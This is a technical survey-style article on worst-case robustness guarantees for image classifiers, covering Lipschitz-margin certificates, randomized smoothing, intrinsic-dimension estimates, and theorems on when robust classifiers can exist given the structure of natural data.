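# Worst-Case Robustness Guarantees Based on the Structure of Natural Data

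## What a worst-case guarantee is, and what structure natural data have

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks. They label ordinary photographs well, but someone who knows the network can usually make it return a wrong label by changing a photograph too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Many defenses withstood existing attacks but failed against better ones, so some researchers turned from testing defenses to proving mathematically that no change of a stated kind can alter the label.

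A classifier receives a color image of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers, which is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The number of dimensions is called the ambient dimension. Some theorems show that no classifier can be robust on data spread evenly over such a space. Natural images, however, occupy a tiny, structured part of it, and researchers are increasingly trying to use that structure to prove robustness guarantees.

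### Robust risk, certificates and attacks

The classifier f assigns a label to an image x, whose true label is y. A guarantee covers a perturbation set, the set of changes δ that the adversary may make to x. This set usually contains every change of Euclidean length at most ε. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point out that a change of length 1.0 could move one pixel value across its full range of 255 levels, or 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

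The quantity of interest is the robust risk, which Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, write as

R(f, ε) = Pr over (x, y) [ some x̄ within distance ε of x has f(x̄) ≠ y ].

An image is drawn from the distribution of natural images, and the adversary then picks the worst change for that image. When ε = 0, R(f, ε) is the ordinary error rate. True robust accuracy is 1 − R(f, ε), which nobody can compute directly for a large network because the ball around each image contains infinitely many points. Exact verification methods exist, but in 2019 Cohen and colleagues knew of none that worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations.

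One can bound true robust accuracy from below and above. A certificate is a proof, for one input and one model, that no change in a stated set alters the prediction, and the certified radius is the radius of the largest ball that the proof covers. Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Every such image is robust, so certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy on the same images. It may be lower, because a proof method can fail on an image that is in fact robust. Attack accuracy is the share of test images that the model still labels correctly after a particular attack. It may be higher than true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack might have fooled the model on some of those images. If certified accuracy is 60% and attack accuracy is 70% on the same 100 images, true robust accuracy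 on them lies between 60% and 70%, and the ten images that survive the attack but have no certificate are undecided.

The word "correctly" matters in both definitions. A classifier that answers "dog" to everything has an infinite certified radius at every input.

No adversary chooses corruptions such as noise, blur, fog or compression, so accuracy under corruption is an average over typical changes rather than the worst case. If the corruption always stays inside the perturbation set, this average is at least as high as true robust accuracy, and often much higher. If the corruption moves the image further than ε, neither number bounds the other.

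In high dimensions, a random change to an image is far less effective at altering a classifier's prediction than a chosen change of the same length. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.5 on each of 3,072 pixel values has a total length of about 28, but its component along any fixed direction is typically only about 0.5. If the classifier's decision boundary is flat and lies at distance 1 from the image, this noise leaves the prediction unchanged about 98% of the time, while an adversary who pushes straight at the boundary can alter it with a change of length just over 1.

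### The margin divided by the Lipschitz constant

The oldest route to a certificate limits how fast the network's output can change. A network F returns one score per class, and the label is the class with the highest score. Suppose that for any change δ the vector of scores moves by at most L times the length of δ:

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

The smallest L for which this always holds is the Lipschitz constant of F. Now let M be the margin at x, meaning the top score minus the runner-up. For the label to change, some class i must catch up with the top class t, so the difference F_t − F_i has to fall from at least M to zero. That difference is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has +1 in place t, −1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. This second vector has length √2, so the difference can fall by at most √2·L·‖δ‖. It follows that no change shorter than

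M / (√2·L)

alters the label. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, built a certification method on this inequality. With a margin of 3 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, the radius is about 1.06.

For a smooth function with one output, the Lipschitz constant L is the largest gradient norm anywhere in the domain. Computing L exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, as Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, but a valid certificate needs only an upper bound, which is easy to compute. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the Lipschitz constant of a composition of two functions is at most the product of their constants, and they prove similar rules for sums and concatenations. Multiplying upper bounds for each layer therefore gives an upper bound for the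 whole network.

The product is usually far too big, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the direction that the next layer stretches most. On a small network with ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found a product bound about 40 times the steepest gradient they found. Using the steepest gradient near each image rather than anywhere would have tightened the bound by only a further factor of 1.13, leaving a gap of 1.82 times to the smallest attack they found. These ratios are rough because the searches may have missed steeper gradients and smaller attacks, but most of the looseness in that network's bound seems to come from multiplying the layer bounds. They therefore used the bound in training, adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class so that the correct class's score had to exceed the others by a margin large enough to certify radius c.

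### An estimate of the bound

Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, tried to avoid the loose product. They proved that a local Lipschitz constant is enough to certify a radius around x. This radius is the gap between two class scores at x divided by the steepest gradient of that gap within a ball around x, capped at the radius of the ball. The theorem requires the true steepest gradient, but their score, CLEVER, uses an estimate. They drew 1,024 random points in the ball, kept the largest gradient norm, and did this 500 times. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, one of the three families that the maxima of large random samples can follow, to the 500 maxima and took its upper end point as the Lipschitz constant.

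Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a fragile network, rounding each pixel value to one of a few hundred levels. The staircase is flat almost everywhere, so every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust although it is about as fragile as before. To answer the objection that a true staircase has no Lipschitz constant, Goodfellow replaced the jumps with steep ramps, narrow enough that random samples almost never land on one.

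A follow-up, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), adapts the score to networks with non-differentiable input transformations of this kind, which helps a user who knows that the staircase is there. The score is still an estimate rather than a bound, and it sometimes failed in the original experiments. A valid certified radius cannot be larger than a successful attack, but for the network Inception-v3, the CLEVER score was larger on 25% of the ImageNet photographs tested when the attack aimed at the least likely class. For two other networks the figure was 4%. CLEVER may be useful for roughly ranking networks, but it does not prove that a network is robust within the radius it gives.

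### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the classifier with one whose robustness guarantee does not depend on the network's Lipschitz constant. Given any base classifier f, it makes many copies of the input x, adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, labels the copies with f, and returns the most common label. The smoothed classifier g is the ideal version of this vote, with infinitely many copies.

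The proof is easiest with two classes. Say that f labels noisy copies of x "cat" with probability p, where p is above one half. An adversary who moves x by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ as well. The old and new clouds overlap, so the share of cat votes can fall only so far. Among all base classifiers that give cat a share p at x, Cohen and colleagues identify the one whose cat share falls most. Its boundary is a flat cut at right angles to δ, with cat on the side that the cloud is leaving. For this worst case the calculation has only one dimension, and the new share is

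Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cat keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). That is the certified radius.

If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. As a check, a shift of length 1.0 leaves cat with at least 63% of the vote, while a shift of 1.2 could reduce its share to 47%. With p = 0.9, the radius shrinks to 0.64.

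When there are many classes, a second formula for the radius, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), uses the vote shares p₁ of the top class and p₂ of the runner-up. It can certify an input on which no class has a majority. For example, if σ = 0.5, the top class has 45% of the votes, and no other class has more than 5%, the radius is 0.38. Delattre and colleagues stress that this formula is statistically harder to use, because one has to bound several vote shares at once, and a careless split of the permitted error among them invalidates the certificate.

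Smoothing is another form of margin-over-Lipschitz certificate. For any f, the transformed vote share Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of x. The label cannot change until this value falls to zero, so the certified radius is Φ⁻¹(p) divided by 1/σ, or σΦ⁻¹(p). The noise level fixes the constant in advance, so there is no need to multiply Lipschitz constants across layers.

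In practice, the vote uses a finite number of noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use 100 to guess the winning class and 100,000 fresh ones to compute a lower confidence limit on its share, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius is wrong. To certify p = 0.99 this way, about 99,100 of the 100,000 votes must agree. Even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of no more than about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on the hardware of the time, and computing time is still the usual complaint. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) puts certification of the 50,000 ImageNet test images at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

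CLEVER and smoothing both draw random samples, but only smoothing yields a proof, because it estimates an average, the vote share. For every possible f, the binomial distribution limits how far a sample average can stray from the true one. CLEVER instead estimates a maximum, which can occur in a region so small that no sample lands there.

On ImageNet, the best model at radius 0.5 had a certified accuracy of 49% and an accuracy of 67% on unaltered images. At radius 3, the best model's figures were 12% and 44%. Adding more noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues also proved that their radius is the largest that can be guaranteed from the vote shares alone. A larger radius therefore requires either a base classifier that handles noise better or more information about the classifier. Knowledge of how natural images are arranged can supply either one.

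### Kinds of structure

Two simple observations suggest that images have such an arrangement, and Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, repeat both. Pixels drawn at random practically never form a meaningful picture. And around any real picture lie many others that one can reach by gradual changes, of brightness or contrast for example. Proofs need something more definite, and they draw on five properties:

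- Low dimension. Photograph one sculpted face from different angles under different lights, at 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture has 4,096 pixel values, but only three things vary: two angles of pose and the direction of the light. The pictures lie on a curved three-dimensional surface, which mathematicians call a manifold. Any direction that leads away from the surface is an off-manifold direction, and natural data do not vary along it.
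- Subspaces. Sometimes the surface is nearly flat. Images of one person's face under changing illumination lie close to a linear subspace of few dimensions, and the images of many people lie close to a union of such subspaces.
- Sparsity. A handwritten 3 is approximately a weighted sum of a few other handwritten 3s, chosen from a training set of thousands of digits. Most of the weights are zero.
- Separated clusters. If every picture of a stop sign differs from every picture of a speed-limit sign by a length of at least 2, a change shorter than 1 cannot carry a picture more than halfway from one class to the other.
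- Symmetry. A photograph of a cat, moved two pixels to the left, is still a photograph of a cat.

These properties overlap, and none guarantees all the others. Subspaces are a special case of low dimension and lead naturally to sparse descriptions. But two classes can each have very few dimensions and still cross, and no classifier is robust near the crossing. In *It Is All About Data*, a survey of 77 papers on data and robustness, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) warn that reducing the dimension can make classes harder to tell apart because it leaves fewer features to distinguish them. They add that there is no standard way to measure separation on real datasets.

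### Measuring intrinsic dimension

Intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which the data vary, does have standard methods. They disagree.

The classic approach counts neighbors. On a d-dimensional surface, the number of data points within distance r of a given point grows like r to the power d. In high dimension most of the points in a ball therefore lie near its edge, and a point's nearest neighbors are all at almost the same distance. The maximum-likelihood estimator turns this into a number. Let T_j be the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbor. The estimate at x is

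d̂(x) = [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k / T_j) ]⁻¹, with the sum over j = 1, …, k−1.

With k = 2, the estimate is 1/log(T₂/T₁). A second neighbor 50% farther away than the first gives an estimate of about 2.5 dimensions, and one only 5% farther away gives about 20. Averaging over the dataset makes the estimate less noisy. Pope and colleagues average the inverses of the individual estimates and then invert that average. The derivation assumes independent samples and a density that is constant within each small neighborhood.

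Their estimates of dimension, for k between 3 and 20, were 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 pixel values. Since nobody knows the true dimension for photographs, they tested the method on generated images. They varied only 10 of the generator's inputs, so the images could have at most 10 dimensions, and the estimates settled near 10.

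That test covers low dimensions only. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, sampled 2,500 points from spheres of 10 to 40 dimensions and found that the maximum-likelihood estimator and two related ones underestimated the dimension, by more as it rose. Their own estimator, which averages a double logarithm of the ratio between neighbor distances, recovered the right values, and it gives higher figures than the two related estimators on MNIST and CIFAR-100. But when they added slight noise to a six-dimensional sphere in an 11-dimensional space, its estimate rose from 6.1 to 8.5, and most of the other methods did no better. This is partly a problem of definition, because data with noise in every direction strictly have the full ambient dimension.

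A newer approach to estimating intrinsic dimension uses a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images. The model computes a vector called the score, which points from a noisy image toward more probable ones. Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022), in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*, proved that when the noise is slight, the score points directly toward the manifold. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) describes the procedure, which is to add a little noise to one image many times, collect the score vectors, and count the independent directions among them by principal component analysis. These directions point off the manifold, so subtracting their number from the ambient dimension gives the intrinsic dimension.

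The results for MNIST are very different. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites diffusion-based values of 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, and describes the maximum-likelihood figures as severe underestimates. All the methods give a dimension well below the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. But a quantity that grows exponentially with the dimension, as the number of training samples does in some learning theorems, is feasible at dimension 13 and far too large at 152. These figures describe the data, and the regions that a trained network assigns to each class may have a different dimension.

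### Guarantees with and without the structural assumption

Uncertainty of this size matters for some guarantees but not for others. Suppose a classifier stores one region of image space for each class and assigns an input to the nearest region. If an image measures 0.1 from the nearest region and 0.9 from the next nearest, a change of length r can raise the first distance by at most r and lower the second by at most r, so the label cannot change for any r below 0.4. This certificate uses only the two measured distances, so it holds whether the image is a photograph, a cartoon or television static.

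Now suppose we assume, without measuring, that every image lies within 0.1 of the region of its true class and that the regions are at least 1 apart. A theorem then gives the same radius of 0.4 for all images and also shows that each label is correct. But if an image breaks the assumption, the guarantee doesn't hold for that image, and the user gets no warning.

The certificate from measured distances holds for any data, and good structure only makes the radius larger or the label more often right. The guarantee from assumed geometry holds only if the data have that geometry. It therefore matters which of the two a result offers when it uses the structure of natural data.

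Smoothing gives an unconditional guarantee, apart from a small chance of sampling error. One can train the base classifier using any theory of natural images. If the theory is wrong, the votes split and the radii shrink, but the remaining certificates are still valid. Pal and colleagues present both conditional and unconditional results in one paper. Their theorems on when a robust classifier exists depend on the shape of the data distribution, but their certificate for data near a union of subspaces stays valid even when the classical conditions on the subspaces fail, although accuracy suffers.

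A guarantee can also depend on a statistical assumption about the data. Park and colleagues replace the 100,000 votes with one pass through a network trained to predict the vote share, then subtract a safety correction fitted on a set of calibration images. The corrected radius is reliable with high probability if new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration images. An input that an adversary has already altered does not come from that distribution, so the guarantee does not cover it. The full vote would still give a valid radius for that input.

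Even an unconditional certificate guarantees only that the predicted label stays the same within the ball. People use labeled test images to learn whether that label is correct, and a certified accuracy of 49% on those images carries over to new images only to the extent that they resemble the test images.

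## When a robust classifier can exist

A method cannot certify robustness that a classifier lacks, and several theorems from 2018 show that for some data distributions no classifier is robust. Each theorem makes its own assumption about how the data are spread. Researchers later looked for distributions that do allow one. Whether a robust classifier can exist depends mostly on how far apart the classes are.

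### Concentration of measure

If a set covers half the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one in seven million points on the surface lie farther than 0.1 from that set. For a half sphere, for example, the typical height of a random point above or below the equator is 1/√3,072, or about 0.018, so almost the whole surface lies within 0.1 of the equator. An isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which sets have the smallest neighborhoods, shows that no other set of this size has a smaller neighborhood than the half sphere. More generally, in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point lies near any set that holds half the mass, a phenomenon called concentration of measure.

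Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied adversarial examples in an artificial dataset. The points lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each point is labeled by its sphere. A network trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack that moved points along their own sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

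Any classifier with errors on the inner sphere has this problem. If it labels a share p of that sphere correctly, the average distance from a point on the sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(p)/√n, where n is the ambient dimension. For n = 500, this bound is 0.10 when p = 99%, and 0.23 when only one point in ten million is an error. The average distance is largest when the errors form a single round cap around a pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the sphere extends to within about 0.10 of the equator, and most points lie near the equator.

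The theorem assumes that the data cover the sphere evenly and that the classifier makes some errors there, so it sets no limit for a classifier without errors. A rule that compares a point's distance from the center with 1.15 labels both spheres perfectly and withstands every change shorter than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a simpler network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited data, it learned a boundary that makes no errors on either sphere. With a million training points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, but more than half of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, and adversarial examples existed.

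*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) extended the argument from spheres to every space with concentration of measure. The concentration function α(b) is the largest share of the data that can lie farther than b from a set holding at least half of the data. If a classifier errs on more than α(b₁) of the data, an adversary who can change each input by up to b₁ + b₂ can cause errors on at least 1 − α(b₂) of the data.

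To see why, let E be the set of errors, and suppose that at most half of the data lie within b₁ of E. The remaining points make up at least half of the data, so their b₁-neighborhood holds at least 1 − α(b₁) of the data. Since E holds more than α(b₁), it overlaps this neighborhood, so some remaining point lies within b₁ of an error. This is a contradiction, so more than half of the data lie within b₁ of E. By the definition of α, all but a share α(b₂) of the data then lie within b₁ + b₂ of E. On the sphere in 3,072 dimensions, we can take b₁ = b₂ = 0.052 for a classifier with a 1% error rate, so changes of length 0.104 cause errors on 99% of the points.

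The assumption here is that the data distribution itself has a concentration function that falls quickly. This is true of Gaussian distributions and of uniform distributions on the sphere and the cube. It is also true of any distribution with independent coordinates, if one measures a change by the number of coordinates it alters.

### The maximum density

Both results count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier's prediction differs from the altered input's own correct label, so a perfect classifier has no adversarial examples by definition. Robust risk instead compares the prediction with the label of the original image. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) uses this second definition, and its limit also applies to perfect classifiers.

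Their images have pixel values between 0 and 1 and therefore lie in a cube. Each class c has a probability density with a maximum U_c, on a scale where the uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. Choose a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube, which is true of every class except perhaps one. Then, with probability at least

1 − U_c · exp(−πε²) / (2πε),

the classifier either mislabels a random image of that class already or does so after some change of length at most ε. (The printed theorem has 2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, correct this from the paper's own proof.)

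The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for the cube. The classifier assigns at least half of the cube to classes other than c, so by the inequality, the points within ε of that region fill all of the cube except a volume of at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε). An image of class c is safe only if it lies in the remaining volume, and the probability of this is at most that volume times the maximum density.

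If a class is spread evenly over the cube, so that U_c = 1, changes of length 1 are enough to get 99.3% of its images misclassified. For comparison, the diagonal of the cube has length 55 in 3,072 dimensions. A companion theorem limits the number of altered pixel values instead of the length of the change. For the same class, altering 200 of the 3,072 values is enough to get all but about four images in a million misclassified.

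The bound depends heavily on the density assumption. If a class fills a box with sides of 0.99 instead of 1, its density is 0.99⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10¹³, and the bound is negative, and so gives no information, until ε reaches about 3. With sides of 0.9, ε must reach about 10, and with sides of 0.5, about 26, which is more than the typical distance between two random points of the cube. The theorem therefore gives no information at the small ε that matter in practice if a class covers even slightly less than the full range in each direction.

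Images that lie exactly on a manifold have infinite density. Shafahi and colleagues reply that one can thicken the manifold by adding a little random noise to every pixel value, and then apply the argument to the thickened data. This makes the density finite, but with noise between −0.1 and 0.1 it can still be as high as 5³⁰⁷², and at that density the bound gives no information for any ε below about 40.

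They also show that higher resolution does not by itself make robustness harder to achieve. They enlarge MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of b × b identical pixels. If every classifier of the small digits fails on a share p of a class under changes of length ε, then every classifier of the enlarged digits fails on at least the same share under changes of length bε, and the converse holds too. The enlarged images are also b times as long, so the adversary gains no advantage. One half of the proof uses a classifier for enlarged digits that averages each block and then applies a classifier for small digits. Averaging never increases the mean squared change per pixel, so this classifier is at least as robust, relative to image size, as the classifier for small digits.

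In experiments, ordinary training did make networks more fragile on the enlarged digits. After adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attack has altered, the length of the perturbation needed to fool the network roughly doubled with each doubling of resolution, as the theorem predicts. Shafahi and colleagues then compared digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 dimensions). The photographs were much easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to photographs varying more and so having a lower maximum density, which is plausible, but nobody knows the maximum density of either distribution.

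### Smooth generators

In 2018, Alhussein Fawzi, Hamza Fawzi and Omar Fawzi replaced the density assumption with one about how images are generated. According to Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, their result is that if a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors into images, adversarial examples exist for every classifier.

The reason is again isoperimetry. If a generator G makes images from vectors z, a classifier of the images also classifies the vectors. For Gaussian vectors, if a set has probability p, the points within distance r of it have probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r). If G has Lipschitz constant L, moving z by r moves the image by at most Lr. Suppose a class contains 10% of the images. The vectors for the other classes then have probability 90%, and the points within distance 1 of them have probability at least Φ(1.28 + 1), or 98.9%. So at most 1.1% of all images, about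 a ninth of the class, stay in the class under every change of length up to L.

This calculation does not depend on the ambient dimension, so it applies even if the images have only a few dimensions. However, it is informative only if L is small. One generator has to produce all the classes, so a continuous path of vectors from a cat to a dog yields a continuous path of images. If real cats and dogs are far apart with almost nothing between them, the generator's output must change very quickly across the gap, which makes L large.

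A conditional generative model, which produces images of a requested class, can avoid this problem by using a separate function for each class. If a classifier errs on a share p of class k, and the generator for that class has Lipschitz constant L_k, the same inequality shows that the classifier's robust risk on the class is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/L_k). An error rate of 1% implies a robust risk of at least 9% when ε = L_k and at least 75% when ε = 3L_k. Researchers computed the corresponding upper limits on robust accuracy from conditional generators trained on two standard image benchmarks. The limits were far above the robust accuracy of the best models of the time, so they gave no reason to think that existing models were near the best possible. But the limits hold for generated images, which may differ from real ones, and a classifier that reaches them may not exist.

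### A necessary condition

Pal and colleagues asked what must be true of the data if a robust classifier exists. They call a distribution concentrated if some set S holds at least 1 − δ of its probability but has a volume of at most C·exp(−nε). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a distribution localized, because "concentrated" is easy to confuse with concentration of measure. Their term is clearer, because a uniform distribution over a sphere shows concentration of measure but is the opposite of localized.

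According to the first theorem, if some classifier f has a robust risk of at most δ for changes of length ε, then at least one class is localized with the same ε and δ. If the classes are equally common, all K are localized, with Kδ in place of δ. The theorem applies to images in a ball B of radius 1 in n dimensions, all at least 0.1 from its edge, with ε at most 0.1.

Since robust risk is an average over classes, at least one class has a robust risk of at most δ. Let A be the region that f assigns to this class, and let A⁻ be the part of A that lies at least ε from every point outside A. An image of the class is safe exactly when it lies in A⁻, so A⁻ holds at least 1 − δ of the class. It remains to show that A⁻ is small. Adding a ball of radius ε around every point of A⁻ gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which bounds the volume of such a sum of two sets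 from below, therefore gives

Vol(A)^(1/n) ≥ Vol(A⁻)^(1/n) + ε·Vol(B)^(1/n).

As A lies inside B, one may replace Vol(B) on the right by the smaller Vol(A). Rearranging gives

Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ · Vol(A),

which is at most exp(−nε)·Vol(A). For n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe part has at most about 10⁻¹⁴¹ of the volume of the region.

A distribution does not have to be very special to meet that figure. A ball of radius 0.9 extends in all 3,072 dimensions, and its volume is 0.9ⁿ times that of the unit ball, the same 10⁻¹⁴¹. The theorem already assumes that images stay 0.1 from the edge, so every distribution it covers lies inside this smaller ball and would be localized if C were the volume of the unit ball. The theorem instead sets C to the volume of A, which is smaller, but if ten classes divide the ball equally, this tightens the requirement only from 10⁻¹⁴¹ to 10⁻¹⁴². The theorem does not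 imply that robustly classifiable data have low dimension, and by itself it rules out very few distributions.

Localization is also far from sufficient for a robust classifier to exist. If two classes both filled the ball of radius 0.9 evenly, no classifier could tell them apart. If each class instead evenly filled its own half of that ball, a perfect classifier would exist, but a typical image would lie only about 0.016 from the boundary between the halves, and fewer than one image in a billion would lie farther than 0.1 from it.

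### Separation between classes

The second theorem gives sufficient conditions for a robust classifier to exist. Each class k must have a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of its images, and at most a fraction γ of the images of class k may lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Pal and colleagues call such a distribution strongly concentrated (strongly localized, in the clearer terminology) and prove that it has a classifier with a robust risk of at most δ + γ.

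The classifier assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k and farther than ε from all the other sets, and an arbitrary label to any remaining point. If an image in S_k is more than 2ε from the other sets, changing it by at most ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so it keeps label k. At most a share δ of the class lies outside S_k, and at most a share γ lies within 2ε of another set. The robust risk is therefore at most δ + γ, which is 3% if δ is 1% and γ is 2%.

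This proof does not depend on the volume of the sets S_k. They could be large and full-dimensional, and the classifier would work just as well as long as they were far enough apart. Once such a classifier exists, the first theorem implies that a set of small volume holds most of some class, so the small volume follows from robustness, which comes from the separation between the sets.

The required separation cannot in general be reduced from 2ε to ε, although Pal and colleagues suspect that a better construction could do this. If two images of different classes are 1.5ε apart, their midpoint lies within ε of both, so any label a classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of them.

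An example on the sphere shows how strong localization avoids the earlier limits. Class 1 lies within an angle of 0.1 of a fixed point P, and its angles from P are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. Class 2 is uniformly distributed over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 is infinite at P, so the bound based on maximum density gives no information. If the classifier's boundary is the edge of class 1, changes of length ε can make it misclassify a fraction ε/0.1 of that class. At ε = 0.02, this fraction is 20%, and the robust risk over both classes is about 10%.

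That boundary is far from the best one. In 100 dimensions, where Pal and colleagues plot the risk, nearly all of class 2 lies near the equator, at an angle of about 1.57 from P. Moving the boundary from 0.1 out to 0.8 mislabels almost nothing, and changes of length 0.5 then succeed on less than 1% of the data. A robust classifier can exist here even though most of class 2 is as spread out as data on a sphere can be, because the other class is small and far away.

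In a second example, two classes cross inside a cube with coordinates between −1 and 1. Class 1 fills a very thin slab around the plane where the first coordinate is zero, and class 2 fills a similar slab around the plane where the second coordinate is zero. Each slab spans the cube in every other direction, so each class has practically n − 1 dimensions. Few images lie near the crossing, so a classifier that gives up there has a robust risk of only about 2ε, or 4% for ε = 0.02.

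Strongly localized data do not satisfy the assumptions of the impossibility theorems, so none of this contradicts them. Suppose two classes each hold half of the data and lie a distance s apart. No change shorter than s can move a class 1 image into class 2, so the concentration function equals one half for every b below s. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues then applies only to classifiers that err more than half of the time. The concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues are also strongly localized, since they have zero volume and lie 0.3 apart. A perfectly robust classifier exists for them, but the networks trained on them were still fragile. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the sphere bound "a warning about geometry, not a proof that real-image robustness is impossible."

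The evidence that natural images are strongly localized is informal. Pal and colleagues point out that a small change to a picture of a dog does not make people see a cat, so images confidently labeled as dogs must be some distance from those confidently labeled as cats. This is a reasonable argument for small ε, but it gives no values for ε, δ or γ and no procedure for finding the sets S_k, which may have extremely complicated shapes. An existence theorem also leaves open how to build the classifier. One way to try is to assign each input to the class with the nearest region.

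### Lower bounds from pairing images

The midpoint argument also gives a lower bound on robust risk without assuming anything about volume or density. If we pair as many cats as possible with dogs at most 2ε away, using each image once, every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair. If the two classes are equally common and this pairing covers 30% of each, every classifier has a robust risk of at least 15%.

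Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal derived bounds of this kind in 2019, and Pydi and Jog in 2020, from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Let moves of up to 2ε be free, let longer moves cost 1, and let D be the lowest average cost of turning the cats into the dogs. D is then the share that no pairing can cover, and

R(f, ε) ≥ (1 − D)/2

for every classifier f. Pal and colleagues quote the bound without the factor of one half, which cannot be right for equally common classes: a classifier that always answers "dog" has a robust risk of one half however close the classes are.

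This bound complements the theorem on strong localization. When the classes lie more than 2ε apart, no pairs exist, the lower bound is zero, and the classifier constructed above has zero robust risk. When many images have close neighbors in the other class, the transport bound gives a level of robust risk that no classifier can go below. It also remains informative for data on a thin manifold, where the maximum density is infinite and the bound of Shafahi and colleagues fails.

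D is harder to compute for natural images in general than for a dataset. Researchers have computed it for pairs of CIFAR-10 classes by treating the available images as the entire distribution. Pal and colleagues did a similar calculation for their theorem on the CIFAR-10 test set. They kept the images with the most distant nearest neighbors, measured the separation among them, and obtained a robust classifier for the fraction they kept. Both calculations are exact for the images used, but new photographs will fill some of the gaps between those images, so the true distribution may allow less robustness than a sample of it.

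### Volume and resolution in photographs

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether image classes are localized. They shrank three collections of high-resolution images to several sizes, which varied the ambient dimension but kept the content the same. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed, and Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 synthetic images from ten generators, and the task is to identify which one made each image.

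For each class, they found the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They enclosed the class in a box aligned with these directions and multiplied its side lengths to get the volume. They report λ = −ln(volume)/n, so e^(−λ) is the geometric mean of the side lengths, or the typical side. The table gives the average λ over classes, with the typical side in brackets. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

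| Collection | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 0.80 (0.45) | 1.34 (0.26) | 1.82 (0.16) | 2.91 (0.05) |
| Food-30 | 0.82 (0.44) | 1.17 (0.31) | 1.53 (0.22) | 2.27 (0.10) |
| ResynthDB | 1.28 (0.28) | 1.66 (0.19) | 2.02 (0.13) | 2.70 (0.07) |

The volume of a box would shrink exponentially with dimension even if its typical side stayed fixed, and here the typical side shrinks too. The box for a VegSeed class has a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ at 32 by 32 pixels and about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴¹ at 96 by 96.

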